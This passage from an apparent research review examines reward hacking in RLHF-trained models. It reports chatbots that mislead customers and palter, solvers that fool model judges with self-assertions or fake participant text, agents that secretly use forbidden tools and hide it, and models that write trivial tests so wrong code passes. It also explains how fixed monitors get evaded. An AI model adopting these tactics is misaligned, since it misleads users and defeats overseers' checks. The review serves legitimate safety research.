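*RLHS* (2026), the published version, also covers restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Hindsight feedback again gave better alignment than immediate feedback, with both PPO and DPO. The result therefore does not depend on shopping, but in all three settings the adviser knows more than the customer about the options. The effects also spread beyond the training task, as they did in the study by Williams and colleagues. Models trained on hindsight feedback did better than those trained on immediate feedback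 on general tests of truthfulness such as TruthfulQA, whose questions many people answer with popular misconceptions.

### Why hindsight should remove the incentive

A customer who rates advice immediately has to predict how the purchase will turn out. That prediction depends partly on the advice, so the chatbot can raise its rating by raising the customer's hopes. Liang and colleagues call the predicted benefit the foresight value. It averages over the customer's beliefs about the world after the conversation. The hindsight value instead averages over outcomes simulated by a world model, which does not read the conversation.

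Suppose a product has a 20% chance of meeting the customer's requirement. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. An honest chatbot gives the true odds, and the customer buys nothing. A misleading chatbot convinces the customer that the product is 95% likely to be suitable.

| | Expected by the customer | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advice, no purchase | 0 | 0 |
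| Misleading advice, purchase | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 |

Misleading the customer gains the chatbot 0.9 when ratings follow expectations and loses it 0.6 when they follow outcomes. The chatbot's words still affect the outcome, but only by changing what the customer buys, which the chatbot is supposed to improve.

The argument does not require an accurate world model. If the simulation put the chance of a suitable product at 30% instead of 20%, misleading advice would earn −0.4, which is still less than honest advice would earn. The simulation does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot cannot make the simulation's errors larger by changing its wording.

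That protection does not cover fixed biases in the world model. Because the simulation is independent of the conversation, the chatbot can't make its errors worse through persuasion, but it can still exploit them. If the world model wrongly gave one brand a 60% chance of being suitable, a purchase of that brand would earn 0.2 on average, and training would teach the chatbot to push it, harming the customer as before.

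The customer's judgement may not follow the outcome exactly either, because it also reflects the conversation. A customer might still forgive a charming chatbot for recommending a bad product.

### Late and invisible harm

Hindsight helps only with harm that shows up before the rating. Liang and colleagues define utility as a sum of rewards over N steps after the conversation, each discounted by a factor γ for every step of delay. If rewards could be equally large at every step for ever, the share of the possible total that falls after the cut-off would be

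γ^(N+1)

With γ = 0.9 and N = 10, this is 31%. With γ = 0.99, which gives the distant future more weight, it is 90%. Whether a television has 8K is clear on the day it arrives, so a short simulation captures nearly everything. Advice about a pension or a course of study may look good for years before it fails. Simulating further ahead helps only if the world model can predict that far. Rewarding a system for later outcomes may also reintroduce reward hacking over several steps.

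Other harm never becomes visible. In the television example, suppose the chatbot steers the customer to A and never mentions that C also has 8K. The customer learns that A has 8K and is pleased, but has paid $422 too much. Or suppose the chatbot wrongly claims that nothing in the shop is suitable. The customer leaves, scores 0 instead of 1, and may never find out, because they have no product to check. Partial hindsight therefore penalizes false promises much more reliably than it penalizes omissions. Liang and colleagues include a failure case in which a chatbot trained with partial hindsight withheld information.

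Real buyers also differ from simulated ones in how often they check the advice. Some never use the feature they asked for, and others blame the manufacturer instead of the adviser. As with the invented quotations in the question-answering experiment, training rewards misleading people again once few enough of them find out.

### How far the conditions measure verification

For Llama-2-7B trained with PPO, final utility was −0.71 when the rater could verify nothing about the outcome (immediate feedback), 0.18 when the rater could verify part of it (partial hindsight) and 0.24 when the rater could verify all of it (oracle hindsight). Almost all of the increase, 0.89 points, came from moving from immediate feedback to partial hindsight. Moving from partial to oracle hindsight added 0.06, which is only about one and a half times the uncertainty in the difference if the paper's margins are standard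 errors.

The effect of hindsight seems closer to all-or-nothing than gradual. Most of the possible harm in this shop came from products that lacked the required feature, and one fact about the purchased product was enough to reveal that the feature was missing. Oracle hindsight could add information about missed bargains and missed products, but these matter less to the score. Revealing the outcome to 10%, 25% or 50% of customers, and training a separate chatbot on each group's judgements, would show how much checking is enough.

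Liang and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the small second step. They argue that the underlying problem is that people mispredict consequences, and that this differs from the problem Lang and colleagues studied, in which people see only part of what a system does. The experiment doesn't separate the two. The customer mispredicts because the feature table is hidden, and hindsight helps by revealing the part that matters. One could separate them by showing the customer the relevant entry before the purchase and still asking for an immediate rating. If utility rose as much as it did with hindsight, the missing information alone would explain the result.

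### What people did

Every comparison used in training came from a language model simulating a customer. Liang and colleagues checked this simulated customer against people, whose answers they pooled to reduce individual differences. It chose the same shop as the better one in every case, and its purchases matched theirs 95% of the time. However, pooling hides the minority who judge differently, which matters because the therapy experiment showed that a chatbot may learn to treat such a minority differently.

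They also tested trained chatbots on 200 people recruited through the research site Prolific, using ten scenarios drawn at random from the test set. In each scenario, ten people consulted a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained with DPO on immediate feedback, and ten consulted one trained with partial hindsight. Participants could ask about the required feature and the price, and received pre-generated replies. Participants then decided whether to buy and rated the service. Afterward, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

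| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback made false claims in eight of the ten scenarios, and the other chatbot made none. People therefore rated a chatbot that usually made false claims as highly as a truthful one until they learned what they had bought.

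The difference in utility is 0.59, and with 100 people per chatbot, chance could move it by about 0.21 either way. But everyone who asked a given chatbot the same question in the same scenario read the same prepared reply, so the study effectively has a sample of ten scenarios. The evidence still holds when counted this way. The chatbots differed in making false claims in eight scenarios, all in the same direction, and the chance of that would be 1 in 128 if both were equally likely to make false claims.

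The difference of 0.05 in the first ratings, on a five-point scale, is well within chance, so these participants failed to penalise false claims but did not clearly prefer them. The simulated customer's judgements, however, evidently favoured misleading answers, since training on them made such answers common. This contrast matters because selection makes convincing errors common only if raters prefer them. Nobody trained a chatbot on real customers' immediate judgements, so it is unknown whether doing so would have as strong an effect. The human study shows that the learned behaviour misleads people, which the experiments of Williams and colleagues could not show.

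### False claims before and after training

Utility could drop because the chatbot misreads the feature table, or because it reads the table correctly but gives a different answer. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined these two possibilities with the models from the earlier experiment. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for whether it is true.

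The researchers took the cheapest of the three products in each of 1,200 scenarios and made three versions of its table entry. In one the product had the feature the customer wanted, in another it lacked it, and in the third the entry was blank. Everything else stayed the same. A language model then classified what the chatbot told the customer about the feature. For Llama-3-8B, the share of replies that claimed the product had it was:

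| Table entry | Before training | After training on immediate feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Blank | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the entry was blank, the chatbot had admitted uncertainty in 62.3% of its replies before training. Afterwards it did so in 9.7%.

A "yes" also became much less informative after training. If the three kinds of entry are equally common, the table confirmed 73% of the answers that a product had the feature before training (87.5 out of 87.5 + 20.9 + 11.8). After training it confirmed 39%, barely above the 33% chance that a customer could have assumed without asking.

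To find out whether the chatbot had become confused, Liang and colleagues asked it a separate multiple-choice question about the feature and took the probability it gave each answer as its belief. They then calculated an index, 1 minus the absolute correlation between those beliefs and its claims to customers. An index of 0 means that the claims perfectly follow or reverse the beliefs, and 1 means that the two are uncorrelated. Training on immediate feedback raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). They conclude that the chatbot had mostly kept track of the truth but had become less committed to reporting it.

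This makes incompetence an unlikely explanation for the false claims, but it is not evidence of a plan to deceive. A habit of answering "yes" to nearly every customer would also produce a high score on the index, because the chatbot's claims would hardly change when its beliefs did. Immediate feedback would reward such a habit. The chatbot's answers still depended partly on the table, since it made the claim less often when the table contradicted it than when the entry was blank.

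Training also increased paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. The researchers estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced a customer's utility when the other kinds stayed the same. With training, the reduction from paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 points, while the reduction from unsupported claims barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.53. These labels are less reliable than the classification of claims about a feature, because people often disagreed about what counts as paltering or empty rhetoric. The language model that assigned the labels matched the human majority 70% to 90% of the time.

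If paltering does become the most harmful tactic, fact-checking each of a chatbot's statements would miss much of the harm, because every statement could be true. A customer who judges the purchase itself would still notice that the product is wrong. *Machine Bullshit* shows how the advice became worse after training on immediate feedback, but it does not test training on hindsight feedback, so the evidence that early ratings made the advice worse comes from the comparison in *RLHS*. Running the same three-way test on the hindsight-trained chatbots would show whether they admit uncertainty when an entry is blank or have only learned to recommend a different product.

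## Language-model judges: adding correct answers, an opponent or the full record

Liang and colleagues made their simulated customer harder to fool by revealing the outcome before the rating. In three experiments from 2026, researchers instead gave a language-model judge the correct answers to some questions, an opponent's criticism of each answer, or the full record of what an agent did, while training continued. A model judge costs little per verdict, so researchers can keep training long after a study with paid raters would have stopped and see whether the judge eventually fails.

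### Correct answers for some of the questions

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics problems. The model wrote six solutions to each problem. The same model, with its current parameters, was then given each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" Each solution's reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "Yes". Training did not use the correct answers.

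Accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90% in a short run, almost exactly as it did when the model was rewarded for matching the correct answer. When Rentschler and Roberts trained for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept climbing. They plot the fall but don't state at which step it began or how low accuracy went, so only its shape can be compared with the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. The solutions from late in training were formulaic, had little to do with the problem, and consisted mostly of assertions that they were correct. Rentschler and Roberts compare the evaluator's weakness to acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content.

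Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward curve smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The models evidently shared enough weaknesses for the same kind of solution to persuade most of them. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that the problem is structural, because a judge's verdicts fail to track correctness when the judge has no reference answer.

The other remedy was to put the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for a fraction of the problems:

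| Problems where the evaluator has the correct answer | Accuracy in long training |
|---|---|
| None | Collapses |
| 1% | Falls slightly |
| 10% | Stays stable |

Long training ruined accuracy when the evaluator could never check an answer, but did little harm when it could check one answer in a hundred. The model, problems and algorithm were the same in each case, so this is the interaction between training length and the evaluator's weakness that a causal test needs.

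### Why one problem in a hundred may be enough

A rough calculation shows how such a small dose could work. Suppose that an evaluator without the correct answer says "Yes" to an honest, correct solution with probability 0.9 and to a manipulative, wrong one with probability 0.99. With the correct answer in front of it, the evaluator gives the honest solution 0.99 and the manipulative one 0.001. Because the reward is a logarithm, manipulation gains ln(0.99/0.9) = 0.095 on an unchecked problem and loses ln(0.99/0.001) = 6.9 on a checked one. If p is the share of problems checked, manipulation pays only when

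0.095(1 − p) > 6.9p

which means that p must be below about 1.4%. If the reward were the probability itself, the gain would be 0.09 and the loss 0.989, and manipulation would pay until p reached 8.3%. The logarithm makes a confident "No" very expensive, which may be why 1% had such a large effect. Each update used 96 problems, so at that dose the evaluator had the correct answer to about one of them.

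The calculation assumes the model cannot tell which problems the evaluator can check. That was true here, because the correct answer appeared only in the evaluator's prompt. But if a developer has correct answers only for certain topics, a model could learn to be honest on those topics and manipulative elsewhere, much as the therapy chatbot treated gameable users differently.

The model also has to be able to solve the problem. If its honest attempt would be wrong too, checking penalises both solutions, so training doesn't favour the honest one. This rarely happens with a model that solves over 90% of its problems, but on harder tasks a small number of checked problems might protect much less.

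Rentschler and Roberts offer a different explanation, that the known answers keep the evaluator's standard of correctness from drifting. The standard could drift because the evaluator was the model being trained. Repeating the experiment with a frozen evaluator, whose standard cannot change, would distinguish the two explanations.

Showing correct answers to the model in training can also do harm. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts gave the model each problem together with its correct answer, then replaced that answer with a random one at test time. Models rewarded for correctness had learned to justify whatever answer they received. During training, deferring to the supplied answer had been a reliable way to be correct, as it was with the arithmetic hints in the experiment by Soubki and colleagues. A model rewarded instead for reasoning that led logically from the question to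 an answer got over 80% of the test problems right.

### An opponent who criticises each answer

Often nobody has correct answers to give the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent's criticism can help instead. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge supplies the reward. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it.

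They compared three conditions:

- **Single player.** The judge reads a solution and gives eight independent verdicts. The reward is the share that accept it.
- **Debate.** The same model also plays a critic, who writes a short criticism of the solution. The judge reads both. If the solver earns r, the critic earns 1 − r.
- **Verifiable answers.** The solver earns 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

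| Condition | Runs | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single player | 3 | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward rose |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | Accuracy held through many steps |
| Verifiable answers | 1 | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the single-player peak and the peak with verifiable answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate peaks higher than single-player, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The 45% is also uncertain because it depends on a single run with verifiable answers. It would have been 57% if that run had peaked one point lower, and 37% if it had peaked one point higher.

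The period after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without correct answers cannot tell when to stop training. In the single-player condition, the solver began to insert text written as if by another participant. About 90% of its solutions contained such text by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

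The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation. Plain accuracy can hide a failure here, because a judge that accepted nearly everything from a solver who is right 72% of the time would also be right about 72% of the time, though its verdicts would carry almost no information. The correlation fell steadily in the single-player condition and held up for much longer in debate.

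The exploits also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. The gap in reward between training and held-out problems was much smaller with the judge than with verifiable answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that exploiting a judge's weakness may work on any problem, while a mathematical technique helps with only some.

### Unequal training in the debate comparison

Some of debate's apparent stability could be due to slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the single-player learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. If these effects simply multiply, each debate step trained the solver about an eighth as much as a single-player step. A full debate run would then correspond to roughly the first 12% of a single-player run, before the exploit had become nearly universal.

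There is some evidence that the debate solver wasn't just learning more slowly. A slower learner should have kept improving, but accuracy under debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training, and matches between earlier and later checkpoints also suggest that both players had stopped improving by then. The comparison with single-player training still needs a single-player run with debate's learning rate and half-sized batches, or checkpoints of both solvers at the same distance from the starting model.

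Changing the judge gives clearer evidence about what causes exploitation. When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, the single-player solver learned to exploit the judge sooner. The solver had the same role and no critic in both single-player conditions, so the weaker judge is the likely reason.

With the weakened judge, adding a critic improved reliability, and letting the solver reply to the critic improved it further. With the reply, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge with criticism alone. The reply adds a third turn, which leaves a smaller share of the batch for training the original solution, so unequal training pressure on the solution may also explain part of this gain.

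### The critic can also fool the judge

The critic gets more reward when the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. If the judge accepts correct solutions with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, being correct raises a solver's chance of acceptance by a − b. A critic that lowers a and b equally leaves this incentive unchanged, so criticism helps only if it lowers b by more than it lowers a.

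It seems to have done so in the main experiment, where the critic often pointed out steps that the solver had skipped. But the critic itself became less honest. It was usually instructed to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did by the end. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues' limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but made subtle errors harder to explain, and the critic still invented quotations when the judge was weakened. They think that a critic will fool the judge unless the rules restrain it.

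Training also brought the solver's accuracy back to a similar peak when the researchers instructed it to give wrong answers. The judge's rewards therefore mattered more than an initial intention to mislead, at least when that intention came from a prompt.

### Agents with a reward for the outcome

A mathematics judge sees the whole solution, but someone who hires an agent may see only its result. Li and colleagues tested this with three small open models in three settings:

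- **Role-playing.** The agent's private work log describes a mistake or misdeed, such as a deliberate fault in a client's software. The client notices the consequence and asks for an explanation. A reward model scores the reply for helpfulness and safety.
- **Search.** The agent answers factual questions and names its sources. It can use a lookup tool that returns the correct answer, but the instructions forbid this. The reward depends only on the answer.
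- **Shopping.** The agent buys a product that fits a request. Two forbidden tools make this easier. The reward depends only on the purchase.

They compared ordinary training on these rewards with training that also used a monitor, a second model that reads the full record and accuses the agent of specific deceptions. A verifier model checks each accusation, and the agent loses reward for each one the verifier supports. The monitor is fixed in one version and trained alongside the agent in the other, where it earns reward for accusations the verifier supports and loses reward for false ones.

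| Setting and measure | Model | Before training | Ordinary training | Fixed monitor | Trained monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing: deception rate | Gemma-3-4B | 88.3% | 93.4% | 60.4% | 6.3% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 80.9% | 76.7% | 22.4% | 9.4% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 69.0% | 30.9% | 96.6% | 7.2% |
| Search: episodes with a forbidden lookup | Gemma-3-4B | 0.2% | 99.7% | 48.0% | 0.0% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 0.9% | 99.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% |
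| | Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 100.0% | 24.8% | 0.0% |
| Shopping: forbidden tool calls per episode | Gemma-3-4B | 5.17 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 1.38 | 1.16 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Li and colleagues write that ordinary training drove deception to nearly 100% in every task. Their figures support this only for search, where the agents went from almost never making forbidden lookups to almost always making them. In shopping, the untrained agents already used the forbidden tools, and training reduced the number of calls. Training still did not make the agents honest, since at most 1.6% of episodes ended in a fully successful purchase without those tools.

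In role-playing, the effect of ordinary training depended on the model. Qwen3-8B confessed to the misdeed in 30.9% of cases before training and 87.2% afterwards. It still softened its motive in 61.7% of cases, for instance by calling a deliberate act accidental. Gemma almost never confessed before training and never did afterwards.

The search agents sometimes hid the lookup too, crediting ordinary search results for the answer. The share of episodes in which they did this rose from at most 0.1% to between 5.2% and 14.6%. The reward did not depend on the source statement, so it gave the agents no direct reason to hide the lookup. The instructions required one to three document citations, which may have led the agents to cite search results out of habit.

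### The full record is not enough

A rater can have all the evidence and still reward a misleading reply. The fixed and trained monitors both read the full record and used the same verifier, but the fixed monitor often failed. For Qwen3-8B in role-playing, deception was far higher with the fixed monitor than after ordinary training. Even the ordinary reward model in that setting received the private log and the agent's reasoning.

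Li and colleagues also tracked training with a simpler, fixed monitor that gave only a verdict. Deception in role-playing and forbidden lookups in search both fell at first and then rose sharply. They explain that the monitor catches obvious lies, but eventually a subtler one gets through, earns a high reward and becomes more common.

The trained monitor kept adapting, and agents trained with it also did more of the work legitimately. In search, they answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without the forbidden tool, compared with 16% to 33% before any training. In shopping, 67% to 86% of episodes ended in a fully successful purchase without the forbidden tools. The monitor reversed an established behaviour, because the search and shopping agents had already learned to rely on forbidden tools when this training began. A three-billion-parameter monitor worked about as well on the eight-billion-parameter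 agent as a monitor of the agent's own size.

### Penalties have to exceed the gain

Li and colleagues state when a penalty should make deception unprofitable. Let A be an honest policy with the highest possible true quality and B a deceptive one. O is observed reward, Q is true quality, and E = O − Q is the evaluation error, as in the inequality of Lang and colleagues. V is the average penalty that a perfect verifier confirms, and λ is the weight on it. Honest behaviour wins if, for every deceptive policy B,

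λV(B) > E(B) − E(A)

This is stricter than necessary. The verifier never penalises A, so A earns more than B whenever

λV(B) > O(B) − O(A) = [E(B) − E(A)] − [Q(A) − Q(B)]

The penalty only has to exceed the gain in observed reward, which is smaller than the gain from error if deception also lowers quality. Suppose A has a true quality and an observed reward of 0.6, while B has a true quality of 0.4 and an observed reward of 0.9. The stated condition requires an average penalty above 0.5, the gain from error, but an average penalty above 0.3, the gain in observed reward, is enough.

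The average penalty depends on how often the monitor catches the deception. If B deceives in every episode and each caught case adds 1 to V before averaging, λ has to exceed 0.6 when the monitor catches half the cases, and 3 when B learns wording that cuts the catch rate to 10%. So a penalty that was large enough early in training can become too small without anyone changing it, which fits the fall and rise under the fixed monitor.

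Li and colleagues extend the guarantee to imperfect verifiers, if the error stays below half of c, the reward for a correct accusation, and the penalty remains large enough. They report errors of 0.18c to 0.49c for their three verifiers. These estimates are twice the higher of each verifier's average error rates, but the theorem's limit applies to the worst error on any possible record. An agent that searches for the verifier's mistakes may find records where the error is much larger, so the low deception rates support the method better than the theorem does.

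### Fooled judges and misled people

None of these experiments tested whether the manipulative answers would fool human raters, and some probably would not. A person would be unlikely to mistake the solver's text for another participant's verdict, or to accept a solution because of repeated claims that it was correct. A person would also probably notice a trick after seeing it in hundreds of solutions, but a frozen judge model does not learn from earlier solutions, so a trick that works on it keeps working.

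Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and solver have similar designs and training data, so the difference between them may not resemble the gap between people and a more capable AI. A judge also has clearer standards for mathematics than for questions of value or taste, where persuasive errors could be harder to recognise.

The way the failure develops is more likely to carry over to human raters than the particular tricks are. Training leads the model to answers that the rater wrongly accepts, and this happens sooner when the rater is weaker. People have weaknesses too, and the question-answering, programming and shopping experiments showed that answers shaped by flawed rewards can mislead them. The results apply directly when a model judge supplies the reward in real training, but it is still unclear whether the answers that fool the judge also fool users.

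A judge's high score can also be misleading when the judge has made no mistake. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes between judges that credit a response with meeting criteria it does not meet and criteria that reward the wrong things even when a strong judge applies them. The judge is fooled only in the first case. Li and colleagues' search reward is an example of the second, because it correctly identified right answers but did not account for how the agent got them.

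### Traits that accompany better answers

An unwanted behaviour can spread even when raters judge quality correctly. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that the word "AI" tended to appear in its better responses but not its worse ones. GPT-4.1 then ranked responses by helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on those rankings with PPO or DPO raised the share of responses containing the word from 19.4% to 100%. Best-of-n selection raised it from 20% at n = 1 to 60% at n = 16.

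When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. Human raters favoured the word by accident, because the better responses they chose tended to contain it. In 36.05% of the pairs they labelled, only the preferred response contained "AI", and in 1.31% only the rejected one did.

A trait can spread without deceiving the rater. Suppose that 20% of responses have some trait, and that 80% of those are good, compared with 40% of responses without it. A perfect rater who picks a good response at random from a large set will pick one with the trait 0.16/(0.16 + 0.32) = 33% of the time, up from 20% before selection.

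To test this explanation, Hahm and colleagues weakened the link between the word and response quality. Under best-of-n, the word's share rose from 11.0% to 33.2% when responses containing it were only slightly better, but did not rise when they were no better.

The reward model mistakenly learned to favour the word itself, scoring the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of closely matched pairs. When the researchers used the same preference data to train other models, whose responses had no such link between the word and quality, the word still became more common, rising from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in another. A harmless coincidence in one model's responses can thus become a preference in the reward and be passed on to other models through training.

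This explanation does not fit the collapses in mathematics, where manipulative solutions spread while accuracy fell. It fits the search agents well, because their forbidden lookups supplied the correct answers. The rise in these lookups to nearly 100% therefore shows agents breaking a rule that the reward did not measure, rather than passing off wrong answers as correct. In role-playing, there is no separate measure of quality with which to distinguish the explanations.

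Showing raters equally good responses with and without the trait would help tell the explanations apart. If the raters do not favour the trait, it may be spreading because it appears in responses that they are right to reward for other qualities. Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked the trait to quality, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such links.

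## One-step and multi-step training compared

A model can also earn undeserved reward by using its early actions to make its later ones easier to reward. Williams and colleagues could not tell how much this adds to manipulation, because their ten-step runs were unstable. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this effect on simpler tasks by training agents on the same feedback and changing only the optimisation horizon (how far ahead training counts rewards). The rater's weaknesses stayed the same, so a difference in behaviour should come from how training passes rewards back to earlier actions.

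The paper distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as a flattering reply does. In multi-step hacking, the agent needs at least two actions, and no single one is enough, as when it blocks a camera and then cheats unseen.

### The two objectives

Write rᵢ for the reward at step i and T for the last step. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the action at step i to increase the expected value of

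rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … + γ^(T−i) r_T

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An action that earns nothing now still becomes more common if it leads to larger rewards later. Myopic optimisation keeps only the first term, rᵢ, which is the same as setting γ to 0.

With only immediate rewards, an agent gets no credit for useful preparation. MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", replaces the missing terms with an overseer's opinion of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. If rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is this approval, training increases

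rᵢᴵ + rᵢᴬ

Ordinary training rewards an action for what happens later, including consequences that nobody predicted, while MONA rewards it for the consequences the overseer expects when the agent acts. Ordinary training therefore rewards preparing a hack whenever the hack later succeeds. MONA rewards the preparation only if it looks good to the overseer. The overseer can discourage it without recognising the hack, as long as the preparation looks less useful than an ordinary action.

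### Which future states each agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show what affects what. An agent has a "control incentive" over a quantity if the graph contains a path from the agent's action, through that quantity, to a reward used to train that action.

An ordinary agent acting at step i has a control incentive over the state its action produces, every later state, and every reward from rᵢ to the end. A MONA agent has a control incentive over the state its action produces, the immediate reward and the approval, but not over any later state or reward.

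The proof follows the arrows from an action to the rewards. An action affects the next state, that state affects the one after it, and each state affects its own reward. Ordinary training counts all of these rewards, so every later state lies on a path to a reward that counts. Under MONA the later rewards still exist but do not count towards the current action, so no path through a later state leads to a reward that does.

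The theorem covers only incentives, so a MONA agent could still prepare a hack by chance or habit. The agent also keeps an incentive to control its own approval, which includes persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. The diagram has no arrow from later states to the approval, but if the overseer looks at later states before approving, there is again a path through those states to the approval.

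### Writing tests and then passing them

In the programming experiment of Wen and colleagues, the researchers chose the weak tests that decided the reward. Here the model writes its own. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, receives a simple Python problem and works in two steps:

1. It writes ten tests. A frozen copy of Gemini scores them from 0 to 1 for whether the inputs are valid and the expected outputs correct. Its instructions do not ask whether the tests cover the whole problem.
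2. It sees its own tests and writes a program. The reward is the share of the tests that the program passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

The test score counts a tenth as much as the code score. The set-up represents tasks that developers cannot check directly, where they rely on the model to help define success.

The researchers trained on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation, each with ten to twenty reliable tests that the model never saw. Ordinary and myopic training scored tests and programs the same way. They differed only in that ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the reward the program later earned. Both methods treated the program-writing step alike because it came last.

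The experiment used ten random seeds for each method. Ordinary training reached a high measured reward but a low score on the held-out tests, while myopic training reached a lower reward and a higher held-out score. The paper plots these results as curves without giving final values, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The models' outputs show how the two scores diverged. After 300 to 400 training steps, both models wrote reasonable programs, but the ordinary model's tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of each word, the ordinary model tested only single words and an empty string, while the myopic model also tested whole sentences. By about step 500, the ordinary model typically wrote one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote a program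 that returned its input unchanged. The myopic model's program called Python's sorting function. Later, the ordinary model settled on programs that returned a constant.

The length penalty made this worse. Returning the list unchanged takes eight fewer characters than sorting it, which reduces the penalty by 0.016. Both programs pass trivial tests, so this small difference is enough to give the wrong program the higher score.

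The starting model was also unusual. Google had already trained Gemini heavily on similar problems, which left little to improve, so the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution. They report that without this prompt, ordinary training still led to the hack and myopic training did not, but the myopic model learned nothing new. The hack therefore doesn't require the prompt, though the prompt may have made it easier to find, because the model was told to write wrong programs and trivial tests let wrong programs pass. Both methods started with the same prompt, so it does not explain the difference in their results.

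### Why myopic training avoided trivial tests

Suppose that the grader gives thorough tests 0.9 and trivial tests 0.8, and that the model's programs pass 80% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Leaving out the length penalty, the rewards are:

| | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Trivial tests | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

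Ordinary training uses the totals, which favour trivial tests by 0.19. Myopic training adjusts the tests using only the first column, which favours thorough tests by 0.01.

The myopic result depends on the grader preferring thorough tests, at least slightly. If it gave trivial tests a perfect score because they contain no mistakes, they would earn 0.10, compared with 0.09 for thorough tests, and myopic training would favour trivial tests too. A grader that checked only correctness could easily do this, since simple tests are easier to get right. Midway through training, both models made errors in their more varied tests, such as expecting "Pandas" instead of "PandaS".

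David Lindner, one of the paper's core contributors, discussed this problem on Filan's AI safety podcast (Filan, 2025). He thought that the grader probably favoured comprehensive tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness, and that this was probably the main reason the myopic model did not write trivial ones. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner defended the grader as a fair model of a person who can't judge tests perfectly but finds ten identical ones odd. That is plausible, but it means the experiment shows myopic training making use of an overseer's mild preference, and doesn't test what happens when the overseer has none.

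Ordinary training used the same grader but overrode that preference, partly because of the weights. In the example, ordinary training would have favoured trivial tests even if the grader had given them zero, because they would still have earned 1.00 in total, against 0.89 for thorough tests. With the grader's scores in the table, it would favour thorough tests only if the tests had a weight above 2, instead of 0.1. Repeating the experiment with several weights would show how much of the gap a developer could close without shortening the horizon.

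A second concern is that, unless the algorithm rescales the rewards, the small weight may simply have led the myopic model's test-writing to change less. Myopic training adjusts the tests using a reward of about 0.1 at most, while ordinary training uses a total about ten times as large. Farquhar and colleagues checked that both models tried multi-step hacks during training, so the myopic model did not avoid them merely because it never found them. But a small reward could leave a model near its starting behaviour even after it had tried such hacks.

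In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided each case from its own summary. In the data, nationality predicted which decision was rewarded. Changing only the applicant's nationality changed the decisions of the agent trained the ordinary way, but not those of the myopic agent.

### Varying the horizon in a gridworld

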